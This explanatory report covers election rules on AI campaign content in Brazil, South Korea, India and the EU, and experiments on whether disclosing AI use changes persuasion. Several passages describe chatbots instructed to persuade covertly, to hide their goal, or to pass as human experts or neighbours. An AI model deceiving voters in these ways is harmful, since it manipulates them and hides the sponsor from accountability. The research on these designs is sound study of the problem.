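Congress hadn't set a national standard even for election deepfakes by August 2026, Axios reports. House Democrats planned to push a deepfake bill in 2027 if they regained power, and they regained it in November. A deepfake law would probably do little about a campaign agent that sends only text.

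## Brazil's electoral court and other authorities that restrict AI in campaigns

In Brazil, a campaign may not let voters talk with an AI version of its candidate, even if the candidate agrees and everyone knows it is an AI. The rule applies nationwide and requires no proof of intent to deceive. It comes from the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), whose seven judges oversee the country's elections, write detailed rules for campaigns and decide cases about them.

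South Korea also bans some AI content, but only close to an election. India and the European Union mostly rely on labels and disclosure.

### How a court makes campaign rules

The Electoral Code and a 1997 elections law allow TSE to issue instructions for carrying out election law, which it must do by 5 March of an election year. TSE has a standing resolution on campaign advertising from 2019, which it amends before elections. Brazil had no federal law on AI in campaigns (Santano, 2025, *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras*), so TSE regulated the subject itself.

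The latest amendments are in the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026). The court published a draft, held a public hearing on 4 February 2026 and received 326 suggestions on the advertising rules. The judges approved the final text unanimously on 2 March, three days before the deadline.

This is much faster than California's attempt to fix its bot law, which failed in committee. But no elected legislator voted for these rules, even though an elected politician can lose office under them. The same judges can narrow a rule when they apply it, as they did in September 2026, about five weeks before the presidential election.

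### What the 2024 resolution requires

The main AI rules are in the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024), which added several articles to the standing resolution.

One article requires a campaign that uses AI to create or alter images or sound to disclose this in an "explicit, prominent and accessible" way and name the technology. Audio needs a notice at the start, a still image needs a watermark and a mention in its audio description, and a video must meet the requirements for both. A leaflet needs a label on every page that contains AI content. Campaigns don't have to label improvements in picture quality, logos, or the customary montage that puts a candidate and a supporter in the same photograph. TRE-MT, the regional electoral court of Mato Grosso, warns in its training slides that making a candidate look younger or more attractive doesn't count as improving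 picture quality.

Another article bans the use of deepfakes to help or harm a candidacy. It covers synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the "image or voice of a living, deceased or fictitious person", "even with authorisation", so Khan's speeches from prison would have been illegal in Brazil despite their caption.

Campaigns may use chatbots and avatars to communicate with people if they follow the labelling rule, but the resolution forbids "any simulation of conversation with the candidate or another real person".

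The sanctions depend on the rule:

- If a campaign breaks the labelling or chatbot rule, the platform must immediately remove the content or shut down the service, on its own initiative or on a judge's order.
- A deepfake counts as abuse of political power and misuse of the media. The resolution provides for "cancellation of the registration or mandate", so a candidate can be out of the race and a winner can lose office. A criminal investigation may follow.
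- Judges can also impose a fine under the elections law, which sets a range of 5,000 to 30,000 reais.
- Platforms share liability if they fail to act immediately against unlabelled AI content during the election period.

### Which campaign chatbots are still legal

AI Anno would be illegal under the chatbot rule, even with a label, because it answered voters as Anno, in his voice. Clark Dean's chatbot is less clear-cut. It identified itself as an AI but sometimes spoke as Dean, which a Brazilian judge could well call a simulated conversation. If the bot had referred to Dean in the third person, it would probably have been legal with a label.

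Ashley, the AI caller in Pennsylvania, did not imitate a real person and identified itself as artificial, so it would satisfy the chatbot rule. But the deepfake ban also covers the voice of a "fictitious person", and Ashley's voice was used to help a candidate. Read literally, one article allows a labeled talking avatar and the next bans it. Members of Abradep, an association of election lawyers, have complained that people confuse generative AI with deepfakes, and want the resolution to define more precisely what it prohibits.

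The ban on authorised clones also disadvantages some candidates with disabilities, because the resolution has no exception for them. A candidate who has lost her voice to illness, for example, could not use a clone of it in her advertisements.

Floriano de Azevedo Marques, one of the judges, offers the best defence of the ban. He argues that synthetic speech is false because the person never said those words, even if the message flatters them, and that voters should decide based on real events. His argument is persuasive when a team writes new lines for a politician who can't check them, but less so when a candidate types a sentence and has software read it aloud.

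### The amendments for 2026

In March 2026 TSE kept the 2024 rules and added several more:

- From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish or promote new AI content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, even with a label.
- Companies that offer AI systems may not rank or recommend candidates, or express a preference between them, even if a user asks.
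- A judge may make the person who published disputed content prove that it is lawful, if proving the manipulation would be too difficult for the accuser. The judge must give reasons.
- Courts can remove the profiles of bots and fake users that repeatedly commit election crimes or spread serious falsehoods about the electoral process.

The 72-hour rule goes further than the ban on deepfakes, which covers only audio and video. A labelled AI picture of a candidate is therefore legal until three days before the vote. Kassio Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted the amendments, says the aim is to prevent unwelcome surprises at the most critical moment.

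The ban on recommendations targets general chatbots such as ChatGPT. It could also affect a company that runs a campaign agent like the one in Wisconsin, whose purpose was to recommend Chris Taylor. The TSE presumably didn't intend this, because its 2024 rule implies that campaigns may use chatbots, but the new text makes no exception for campaign chatbots.

The burden-of-proof rule helps victims of a convincing fake, who may not be able to show how it was made. It could also help a politician caught on a genuine recording, who could claim that it is AI-generated. A journalist who got the recording from an anonymous source might struggle to prove that it isn't. The requirement to give reasons offers some protection, but much depends on the judge.

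The TSE also banned AI providers from producing sexual images of candidates. In a University of Brasília dissertation, Azevedo examined 101 rulings by regional courts on the 2024 municipal elections and concluded that deepfakes of women candidates are a form of gender-based political violence.

Platforms must now submit plans for complying with these rules, and the TSE issued detailed requirements for them in late July in *Portaria nº 463, de 27 de julho de 2026* (2026). The free-expression group Artigo 19 (2026) found that the court had accepted some useful suggestions on the March amendments but had left ambiguities and gaps for judges to resolve.

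The advertising rules still have one large exception, for messages that a person sends consensually, in private or in a restricted group. A voter can therefore forward a deepfake to her family without breaking the rules. A texting agent couldn't use this exception, because the sender has to be a human being.

### Obama, Taylor Swift and the mayor of Fortaleza

Evandro Leitão, a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza in 2024, posted a TikTok video in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo appeared to endorse him. He was fined 15,000 reais (roughly $3,000) but argued that the video was an obvious joke with crude editing. A regional court cancelled the fine, finding that the video could neither help nor harm a candidacy.

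The TSE restored the fine, and the judges upheld it unanimously in May 2026. In *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026), they held that the deepfake ban is "objective", meaning that digitally falsifying content for an election is enough to violate it, whether or not the content could mislead anyone.

Leitão won the election. Read literally, the 2024 resolution says a deepfake leads to loss of office, but his opponent had filed a complaint about irregular advertising, which could lead only to a fine. TSE (2026), in a companion resolution, softened the position slightly. Illegal AI content always counts as misuse of the media, but it counts as abuse of power only if the circumstances justify it. The fine Leitão received took about nineteen months to become secure, too late to help voters in 2024.

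The judges acted faster in a case from the 2026 campaign. On 13 June, Lindbergh Farias, a congressman allied with President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, posted an AI video of Lula's team beating its opponents at football. The opponents included Flávio Bolsonaro, a senator preparing to run against Lula. The video had no clear AI label. In TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), dated 14 August, the court unanimously confirmed an order to remove the video.

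The order let Farias keep criticising Bolsonaro, even harshly, and repost the video with a proper label. The court refused to make platforms block copies automatically, because this might also block journalism and legitimate criticism.

But if the ban on deepfakes was as strict as the court had held in May, a label shouldn't have been enough. The video altered the images of real people to help Lula, just as Leitão's had used celebrities to help him. Azevedo Marques pointed this out in a separate opinion, in which he agreed with the removal but thought the video broke the deepfake ban as well as the labelling rule.

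### The AI version of Jair Bolsonaro

The court's most important ruling on deepfakes concerned Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign. His father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, was under house arrest after a court sentenced him to 27 years in prison for leading a coup attempt. On 25 July 2026, the Liberal Party's national convention showed a video in which an AI version of him endorsed his son for president. Correio Braziliense (2026) noted that the TSE's ban covered such videos even if the person depicted had consented.

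Jair Bolsonaro apparently had not consented to the video. Souza and Mac Cord (2026) report that his lawyers told the Supreme Court he had not authorised the use of his image and voice, and could not have done so because of the isolation judges had imposed on him. The lawyers had a reason to say this, since a message to the convention might have broken the restrictions on him. If they were right, the video was impersonation, whereas Khan's party could at least point to notes from his cell.

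A coalition of parties that included Lula's asked TSE to act against the video. On 1 September the judges refused by four votes to three, and set general rules that were much less strict than the ones they had applied to Leitão. Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026) reports three main points:

1. AI content is a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to pass for a genuine recording and aims to create, reproduce or alter a person's image, voice or statements.
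2. The deepfake ban applies only to electoral advertising.
3. Streaming a party convention online doesn't automatically turn an endorsement made there into early electoral advertising.

Meio News reports a five-to-two vote on the second point, while the news agency AP (2026) links that vote to the definition of a deepfake. Both may be describing the same decision, since AP's definition concerns deepfakes in political advertising. AP also reports that the majority considered the convention a private event held before the candidacy officially began.

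The 2024 resolution contains support for each side on the second point. The article that bans deepfakes begins by referring to electoral advertising. But another article extends the AI rules to political content outside the campaign period, which suggests that the court once intended a broader scope.

The realism test is a bigger change. In May, Nunes Marques, André Mendonça and Antonio Carlos Ferreira joined the unanimous ruling against Leitão, which did not accept crude editing as an excuse. In September, the same three formed the majority with Dias Toffoli, who had since joined the panel. Leitão's argument would have had a much better chance in September.

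The test does help resolve the conflict between the rules on avatars and those on fictitious people. A cartoon guide with a robotic voice, or a blue-skinned avatar like Gaitana, is unlikely to pass for a recording of a real person, so a campaign could use it with a label. Khan's victory speech would be harder to judge, because its voice was recognisably his but slightly robotic. AI Anno would probably still be illegal however unrealistic it looked, because the rule against simulated conversations is separate from the ban on deepfakes.

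Before the ruling, Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported that it could affect more than 50 cases, including ones about simulated endorsements and non-existent polls. Campaigns entered the last month under a different understanding of the ban than the one they had followed over the summer.

### South Korea and AI Yoon

South Korea at first allowed what Brazil now prohibits. In the 2022 presidential campaign, the conservative candidate Yoon Suk-yeol had an avatar called AI Yoon that answered voters' questions in short videos. The company DeepBrain AI built it from about 20 hours of recordings. Yoon's staff chose the questions and wrote the answers, many of them jokes. The National Election Commission allowed the avatar as long as the campaign identified it as a deepfake and didn't use it to spread false information.

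AI Yoon was safer than AI Anno in one respect, because a person approved every answer. But it accustomed voters to seeing a realistic copy of Yoon say things he had never said. Before the local elections that June, a video circulated of a fake Yoon endorsing a candidate for head of Namhae county. Yoon was president by then, and South Korean presidents must stay neutral in elections, so a real endorsement would have been a scandal.

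In December 2023 South Korea's National Assembly amended the Public Official Election Act. For the 90 days before an election, nobody may make or distribute AI-generated sound, images or video for campaigning if it is hard to distinguish from reality. As in Brazil, neither consent nor a label makes it legal. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won (around $35,000). Before the 90 days begin, campaigns may use such content if they label it, and those that don't can face an administrative fine of up to 10 million won.

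The commission acted against nearly 400 items in the 2024 parliamentary election and more than 10,000 in the presidential election of June 2025. Most cases ended in requests to delete the content, and very few people faced prosecution. The increase doesn't show whether the ban deters anyone, because AI tools had improved and the commission was looking harder.

South Korea's ban has always applied only to realistic content, a condition that Brazil's court added only in September 2026. The South Korean ban covers only audio and visual content, so campaigns can still use text chatbots. A chatbot that answers in the candidate's name would be legal in South Korea even on the last day of a campaign, but it would break Brazil's rule against simulated conversations.

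### India's advisories

India's Election Commission issues advisories to political parties under its constitutional power to supervise elections, but has written no comparable ban. In May 2024, during the general election, it told parties to remove deepfakes within three hours of learning about them. In January 2025, it asked them to label AI content.

An October 2025 advisory requires the label to cover at least 10 percent of the visible area, or the first 10 percent of an audio recording. Parties must name whoever is responsible for the content and keep records of how they made it. They may not misrepresent a person's identity, appearance or voice without that person's consent.

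A precise size requirement prevents the kind of small print that Ken Paxton used in Texas. But the audio rule works only for recordings, because nobody can work out the first 10 percent of a phone agent's call before knowing how long the call will last. Even in a recording, the label can be longer than necessary. A four-minute speech like Khan's would need a 24-second label, though saying "this is AI" takes much less time.

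In India, unlike in Brazil, a living politician can consent to being cloned. The rule is less clear for politicians who have died. In 2024 the DMK, a party in the state of Tamil Nadu, showed AI videos of its former leader M. Karunanidhi, who had died in 2018. His party and family may have approved the videos, but the advisory doesn't make clear whether their approval is enough.

The advisories set no fines. The commission can reprimand a party or stop a politician from campaigning for a few days, and the police can use general criminal laws against impersonation or forgery. Most violations probably end with the party deleting the post.

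### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is closer to the American bot disclosure laws, but it isn't limited to elections. Under Article 50, companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that people learn, by the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. A company can omit this disclosure if it would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are dealing with an AI.

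This duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The EU amended the act earlier that year and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but did not change this date. Providers of generative systems already on the market got a few more months to meet a separate duty to mark their output in a form other software can detect.

Article 50 avoids the main weakness of California's SB 1001 because it doesn't require proof of intent to deceive. It also clearly covers text messages. But the duty to disclose a chatbot falls on the provider, and campaigns usually buy their agents from vendors. A campaign that removed a vendor's built-in disclosure might argue that it had no duty to disclose. This argument would fail for a voice clone, because anyone who uses an AI system professionally to produce a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial.

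National authorities enforce the article, with fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since 10 October 2025, requires political advertisements to carry information that a bot disclosure omits. They must be labelled as political, name their sponsor and link to a notice about their funding. A campaign that uses personal data to target people online needs their explicit consent and must disclose whether AI helped choose the audience. Fines can reach 6 percent of annual income or budget.

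A paid texting agent would probably have to follow both sets of rules. Under them, the Wisconsin voters would have learned that "virtual assistant" meant an AI and that Defend Our Courts, not Taylor, was paying for it. It is less certain whether each answer in a conversation counts as an advertisement, because the drafters were mostly thinking of messages that a sponsor prepares in advance.

### The four systems compared

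| | What it covers | Ban or label | Who enforces it | Penalty | An avatar like AI Anno |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | AI images and sound, deepfakes, and chatbots in campaigns | Labels, plus bans on deepfakes and simulated conversations with real people | TSE and lower electoral courts | Removal, fines, loss of candidacy or office | Illegal |
| South Korea | Realistic AI sound, images and video used for campaigning | Ban for 90 days before the vote, label earlier | National Election Commission and prosecutors | Up to 7 years in prison or 50 million won; up to 10 million won for a missing label | Probably illegal in the last 90 days, legal earlier with a label |
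| India | AI content from parties and candidates | Label, plus a ban on misrepresenting people without consent | Election Commission | Removal within three hours, reprimands; criminal law in serious cases | Legal with consent and a label |
| European Union | AI systems that interact with people, deepfakes, political advertising | Disclosure and labels | National authorities | Up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover; up to 6% of income or budget under the advertising rules | Legal with disclosure |

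AI Anno would be most at risk in South Korea because its voice was cloned from Anno's. With a cartoon voice, it might have been legal there throughout the campaign. In Brazil it would also have had to stop speaking as Anno.

Brazil's rule makes the most sense as a way to stop avatars from making promises on a candidate's behalf, which a label can't prevent. But a bot barred from speaking as the candidate can still misstate his policies in the third person, and the ban takes away a tool that Anno used to learn what voters wanted to ask. A narrower rule, which none of the four authorities has tried, could have let candidates use such avatars if they published every answer and corrected mistakes within a day.

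## What telling people that they are dealing with an AI changes

Suppose a voter learns that the "virtual assistant" texting her about a judge is a chatbot. Lawmakers could hope that this will do one of four things:

1. Correct a false belief, if she thought she was texting a volunteer.
2. Make her harder to persuade.
3. Let her leave before she spends time on a conversation she doesn't want.
4. Make the sender answerable, so that she can blame somebody if the answers are wrong.

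A disclosure can do one of these and fail at another. Most experiments have measured persuasion, and in most of the recent ones, people who learn that they are dealing with an AI change their minds about as much as people who don't. Telling them that the AI is trying to persuade them makes much more difference.

### Correcting a false belief

Telling people that a chatbot is an AI can't correct a mistake if they already know it is one. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy. Only some of them saw a label identifying it as an AI, but in every group, 98 to 99 percent said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot. Almost 30 percent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

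People are less sure who or what wrote text that just appears in front of them. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about public policy. Among those who were told nothing about its author, 39 percent thought a human had written it, 31 percent thought an AI had, and the rest didn't know, so an AI label would have told most of them something new.

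A chatbot can also pass for a person if somebody tries to deceive people. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some participants they were talking with an "expert", who was really GPT-4o. In their final comments, 45 percent of this group clearly described the expert as human, and 21 percent suspected an AI.

Texting agents probably fall in between. The British chatbot wrote long, polished answers, which may have revealed that it was an AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), an AI had to write about 50 words at a time and wait a minute and a half before each reply. People rated it 7.5 points more human-like, on a 100-point scale, than an AI without these limits. Text messages are usually short, and a person usually writes the first one, so a texting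 agent may well fool more people than a website chatbot.

Labels might also make people trust unlabelled fakes more than they do now, if they come to expect a label on everything synthetic. Kramer's fake Biden call, for example, might have fooled more people in a state where every honest campaign labelled its voice clones. The size of this effect is uncertain. In 2024, nearly a third of the readers in Gallegos and colleagues' unlabelled group guessed that an AI had written the text, and widespread labelling could weaken that suspicion.

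### How persuasive chatbots are

Disclosure matters partly because chatbots can change minds. A 2023 review of 121 experiments, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, found that AI and human communicators were about equally good at changing attitudes.

Newer models persuade better than people, at least in writing. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments in which 6,923 people had text conversations with an AI or a human, without learning which. The humans included professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm and 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. On a 100-point scale, the AI moved people's views of British policies 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 further than the canvassers did. In another test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared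 with a chat about something unrelated, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A campaign agent that sends short texts may therefore lose much of its advantage.

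Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether chatbots could influence voters' choice of candidate. Before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans talked with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale in about six minutes. Similar chatbots moved Canadian and Polish voters by about 10 points.

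Accounts conflict over what these participants knew. A press summary from Nature Asia (2025) states that they were aware the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the researchers' own description of the American experiment, participants were told that they would talk with an AI, that it was "neutral and non-judgemental", and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. They learned about the persuasion only in the debriefing. The researchers' description is more detailed and closer to the source, so it is probably right. If so, these voters' views still shifted even though they were fully informed that they were talking to a bot and were misled about its purpose.

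### Whether an AI label weakens the argument

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment is the cleanest test for chatbots because everyone talked with the same bot and only the disclosure varied. Each participant rated one of 60 policies before and after the chat. One group saw no label, while another saw a card before the chat and a banner throughout, both stating that their partner was an AI. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and by 13.1 points with it, and the experiment was large enough to rule out a labeling effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

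Nearly 98 percent of the people who saw the label recalled it, so they hadn't overlooked it. It probably had no effect because they already knew they were dealing with an AI.

That can't explain what happened in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, where most readers didn't know. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same message about it. Some were told that an expert AI model had generated the message, some that a human policy expert had written it, and some nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Support rose about 1 point less with the AI label than with the human one, which could easily be chance, and by practically the same amount with the AI label as with no label. Older readers, however, reacted about 3 points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

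However, the word "expert" may have hidden some distrust of AI. Most disclosure laws require a campaign to say that it is using AI, and these disclosures don't normally describe the AI as an expert.

Two experiments on conspiracy theories had conflicting results on whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it passes as human. Boissin and colleagues had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. Confidence fell by about 10 points for the conspiracy theories and about 5 for the other beliefs. Whether people thought they were talking with an AI or an expert made no detectable difference.

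*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with 554 people in the US and Britain who believed a conspiracy theory about Covid-19. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among people who knew they were talking with an AI, and by about 13 points among people who believed they were talking with a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers invented these personas and gave them backstories, spelling mistakes and office hours.

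Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about who is talking when the subject is their own health, and that opinions of chatbots may have worsened since the earlier experiment. Their participants also found the supposed humans more neutral, which may partly reflect the modest jobs the researchers gave them. Another possible reason the results differ is that the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, so the rest of that group may have been unusually trusting. But Boissin and colleagues still found no difference when they left out the people who had detected the AI.

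If the Covid result carries over to politics, bot disclosure could matter most where a campaign passes its bot off as a person. A label would make little difference to a website chatbot that everybody already recognises as a bot, but it could remove nearly half the effect of an agent that voters take for a neighbour named Emma.

Earlier research was also mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments with an AI label significantly less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label. In another, the label made little difference when messages matched the reader's personality. The results may differ partly because researchers asked different questions. A reader can call an AI's argument unconvincing and still report a different opinion of the policy afterwards, and Gallegos and colleagues point out that ratings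 of a message's quality don't reliably indicate how much it changes people's views.

Labels seem to work better on images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments with AI-generated images in social media posts. Labels reduced belief in what the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. These effects are usually considered small, but they were clear in both experiments. Labels had a smaller effect on people's willingness to share the posts, reducing it by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations.

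Labels understandably affect pictures and arguments differently. A fake photograph persuades people because they take it as evidence that something happened, and a label takes away their reason to do so. But an argument that a sales tax cut would mostly help big spenders is no better or worse once the reader learns that an AI wrote it.

### Disclosing the aim

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also had a third group, whose card stated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the policy it would promote, and quoted the instructions, including the one not to reveal the goal. This group's support rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other two. Everyone in the experiment had heard that the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy, so people could have guessed most of what the card said, but reading it apparently still made them harder to persuade.

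The experiment can't show whether people reacted to the chatbot's goal or to learning that it had been instructed to hide that goal, because the disclosure revealed both. A campaign agent that had never been given such instructions might lose less by disclosing its purpose.

A more general warning works about as well. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans who talked with a chatbot about housing or another political topic. Before the chat, some read a few sentences explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate and that the models may present information selectively. The chatbots moved unwarned people's views by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and the warning cut that change by 48 percent, which is only a few points. Also telling some participants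 which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference. One standard notice on every political chatbot might therefore provide most of the protection, without relying on campaigns to describe their own motives honestly.

Warnings can also make people less receptive to accurate information. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), researchers told ChatGPT to stay truthful and had it try to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. People who had first read a strongly worded warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party changed their views 28 percent less than people who saw no warning. They also wrote more and argued back more, rather than losing interest in the conversation. A party could use this tactic against a rival's texting agent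 by telling its own supporters in advance that the agent lies, whether or not it does.

An eight-week experiment seems at first to show the opposite. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a general-purpose chatbot they had built. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary version for eight weeks, then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. Eight weeks of covert argument changed support for paying everyone $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, while the one open conversation changed it by 21 points.

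This experiment varied how openly a chatbot tried to persuade people. All of them knew they were using a chatbot, so the experiment did not measure the effect of learning that it is a machine.

It also doesn't show that openness makes a chatbot more persuasive, because the open chatbot also argued more. It spent the whole conversation on basic income and typically devoted 212 words to sentences that named it. The covert chatbot never raised the subject with 40 percent of its users, and when it did, it typically spent only 54 words on it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a chatbot the same instructions for everyone and found that admitting its aim halved its effect. Both results can be true, since a campaign that admits its aim may lose half of its persuasive power but still persuade more than one that hardly ever mentions the subject, which may lose nearly all of it.

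### Letting people leave

Laboratory experiments are a poor guide to whether disclosure makes people leave, because researchers pay participants to stay. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to complete at least two rounds of chat. Of the 1,025 people who reached a disclosure card, 15 left before the conversation started, 10 of them after seeing the card that revealed the chatbot's aim. Those who read that card and stayed sent an average of 3.4 messages, slightly more than the 3.0 sent by people who saw no disclosure.

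A voter loses nothing by ignoring a campaign text, so her situation resembles that of a customer who gets a sales call. In 2019 Luo and colleagues found that customers bought far less if they learned before the call that the caller was a bot. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found in the same year that people cooperated less with a bot when they knew it was one. These bots were much less capable than current ones, and people who have since got used to chatbots might be more patient with them.

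The sales result is compatible with the finding that AI labels don't weaken arguments. A customer who hangs up never hears the pitch, so disclosure can cut sales without making the pitch less convincing to those who stay. In a paid experiment almost everyone stays, so this effect disappears.

Disclosure helps people who use it to leave a conversation they didn't want, even if it doesn't persuade anyone to think harder about politics. But if a texting agent doesn't disclose that it is an AI until its first reply, the voter has already shown the campaign that she reads its texts by answering one.

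Convos's co-founder thinks disclosure makes some people more willing to reply. Any campaign could test this by including the disclosure in a random half of its opening texts and comparing the reply rates.

Asking people whether they would stop using a chatbot isn't enough, because they may not do what they say. Users of Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot rated it as more biased than the ordinary version and were 0.11 standard deviations less inclined to keep using it. Yet during the eight weeks they used it about as much as everyone else, perhaps because the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.

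### Making the sender answerable

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that the AI label alone did not lead people to punish the campaign, though candidates may worry that it will. People who learned about the chatbot's aim did judge the campaign more harshly. On seven-point scales, they rated its methods about a third of a point less acceptable, and their support for tougher penalties was higher by a similar amount.

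This campaign was unnamed and promoted a policy. A named candidate who labels an AI-generated attack on a rival might fare worse. If so, candidates who obeyed the law would lose votes to those who ignored it, which would give them a reason to leave the label off. Penalties are supposed to keep them from doing so.

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) lists the penalties in state laws that require labels. Florida treats a missing disclaimer as a crime. Colorado's penalty is at least 10 percent of what the advertiser paid to promote a deepfake, which is sensible because the penalty grows with spending. New Mexico caps civil penalties at $20,000 in total, which a well-funded Senate campaign could treat as an advertising cost. In Washington, Indiana and Idaho, the listed remedy is a lawsuit by a candidate, which does nothing for voters misled by the advertisement.

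Voters have nobody to complain to unless a chatbot names its sponsor, even if it admits its aim. The name matters because voters are bad at catching a chatbot's mistakes. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Someone outside the conversation has to check the claims, and that person needs to know who the sponsor is and be able to read what the chatbot wrote.

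### From paid conversations to real campaigns

Nearly all of these experiments recruited participants from online survey panels, who tend to be more familiar with AI than the general public. These participants may recognise a chatbot faster than a retired voter who has never used one, so the experiments may underestimate how often a disclosure would correct someone's belief that they were dealing with a human. The experiments may also overestimate the effect of warnings, since participants usually saw a warning only once. If a notice appeared on every political text, people might stop reading it, as they have with cookie banners.

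The experiments also ensure that a persuasive conversation takes place. Velez and colleagues chose a subject that comes up easily, but their covert chatbot raised it in only 3.4 percent of conversations. They also cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. With a campaign agent, the campaign starts the conversation and the candidate is the subject. In that respect it is closer to the open conversation than to the covert one, but only for the roughly one in a hundred voters who reply.

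These results allow a better guess about the effect in Wisconsin, where just over 10,000 people answered the texts about Chris Taylor. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, the share of participants intending to vote for Harris rose by about 2 percentage points after they talked with the pro-Harris chatbot. A Canadian chatbot that used facts to promote the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, gained him about 7 points. At those rates, the Wisconsin agent would have won Taylor between 200 and 700 votes. Undecided voters in a little-known judicial race may be easier to persuade. If the effect were 21 points, as in the basic income experiment, the agent would have won her about 2,100 votes. Even that is less than 1 percent of her lead, and it assumes that people who replied to a text talked for as long as paid participants did.

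Most of the effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is somewhat reassuring about slow changes in public opinion, but less so about elections, because campaigns can reach voters shortly before the vote, as Defend Our Courts did by sending its texts in the last three weeks.

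## How voters judge a machine as a candidate

People can find a chatbot persuasive without wanting it to represent them. In most polls, only a minority would let an AI govern, but support depends heavily on the question, and headline results have ranged from under 4 percent to 51 percent.

The 51 percent comes from IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021), for which the Spanish university polled 2,769 adults in nine European countries, the US and China that January. The university asked a different question for *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019), and it asked about bosses instead of politicians for *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025).

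Two other projects used more precise questions. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) analysed answers given in November 2024 by 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, questioned 1,103 people in 69 countries in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues.

| Survey | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2019 | An AI making important decisions about running the country | 25% in favour |
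| IE University, 2021 | Fewer members of parliament, with an algorithm taking the seats | 51% of Europeans in favour |
| Pickering and colleagues, UK, 2024 | "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" | Nearly 80% "do not support at all" |
| IE University, 2025 | A flawless AI boss or a human one who sometimes makes mistakes | 9.7% chose the AI |
| Collective Intelligence Project, ninth round | Whether AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives | 36.6% agreed |
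| Collective Intelligence Project, ninth round | How they would most like their community to make decisions | 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them |

### Why the answers differ so much

In 2021 IE University asked people for their views on "reducing the number of national parliamentarians" and giving the vacated seats to an algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". König (2022) points out in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* that someone who only wants fewer politicians could say yes. A sceptic would also doubt the question's premise that the algorithm would serve the respondent's interests. Respondents had to pick one of four degrees of support or opposition and could not answer "I don't know", although the survey allowed that answer to many other questions.

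The university then announced that over half of Europeans supported "replacing their parliamentarians with algorithms". The announcement went further than the question, since a smaller parliament would still have human members.

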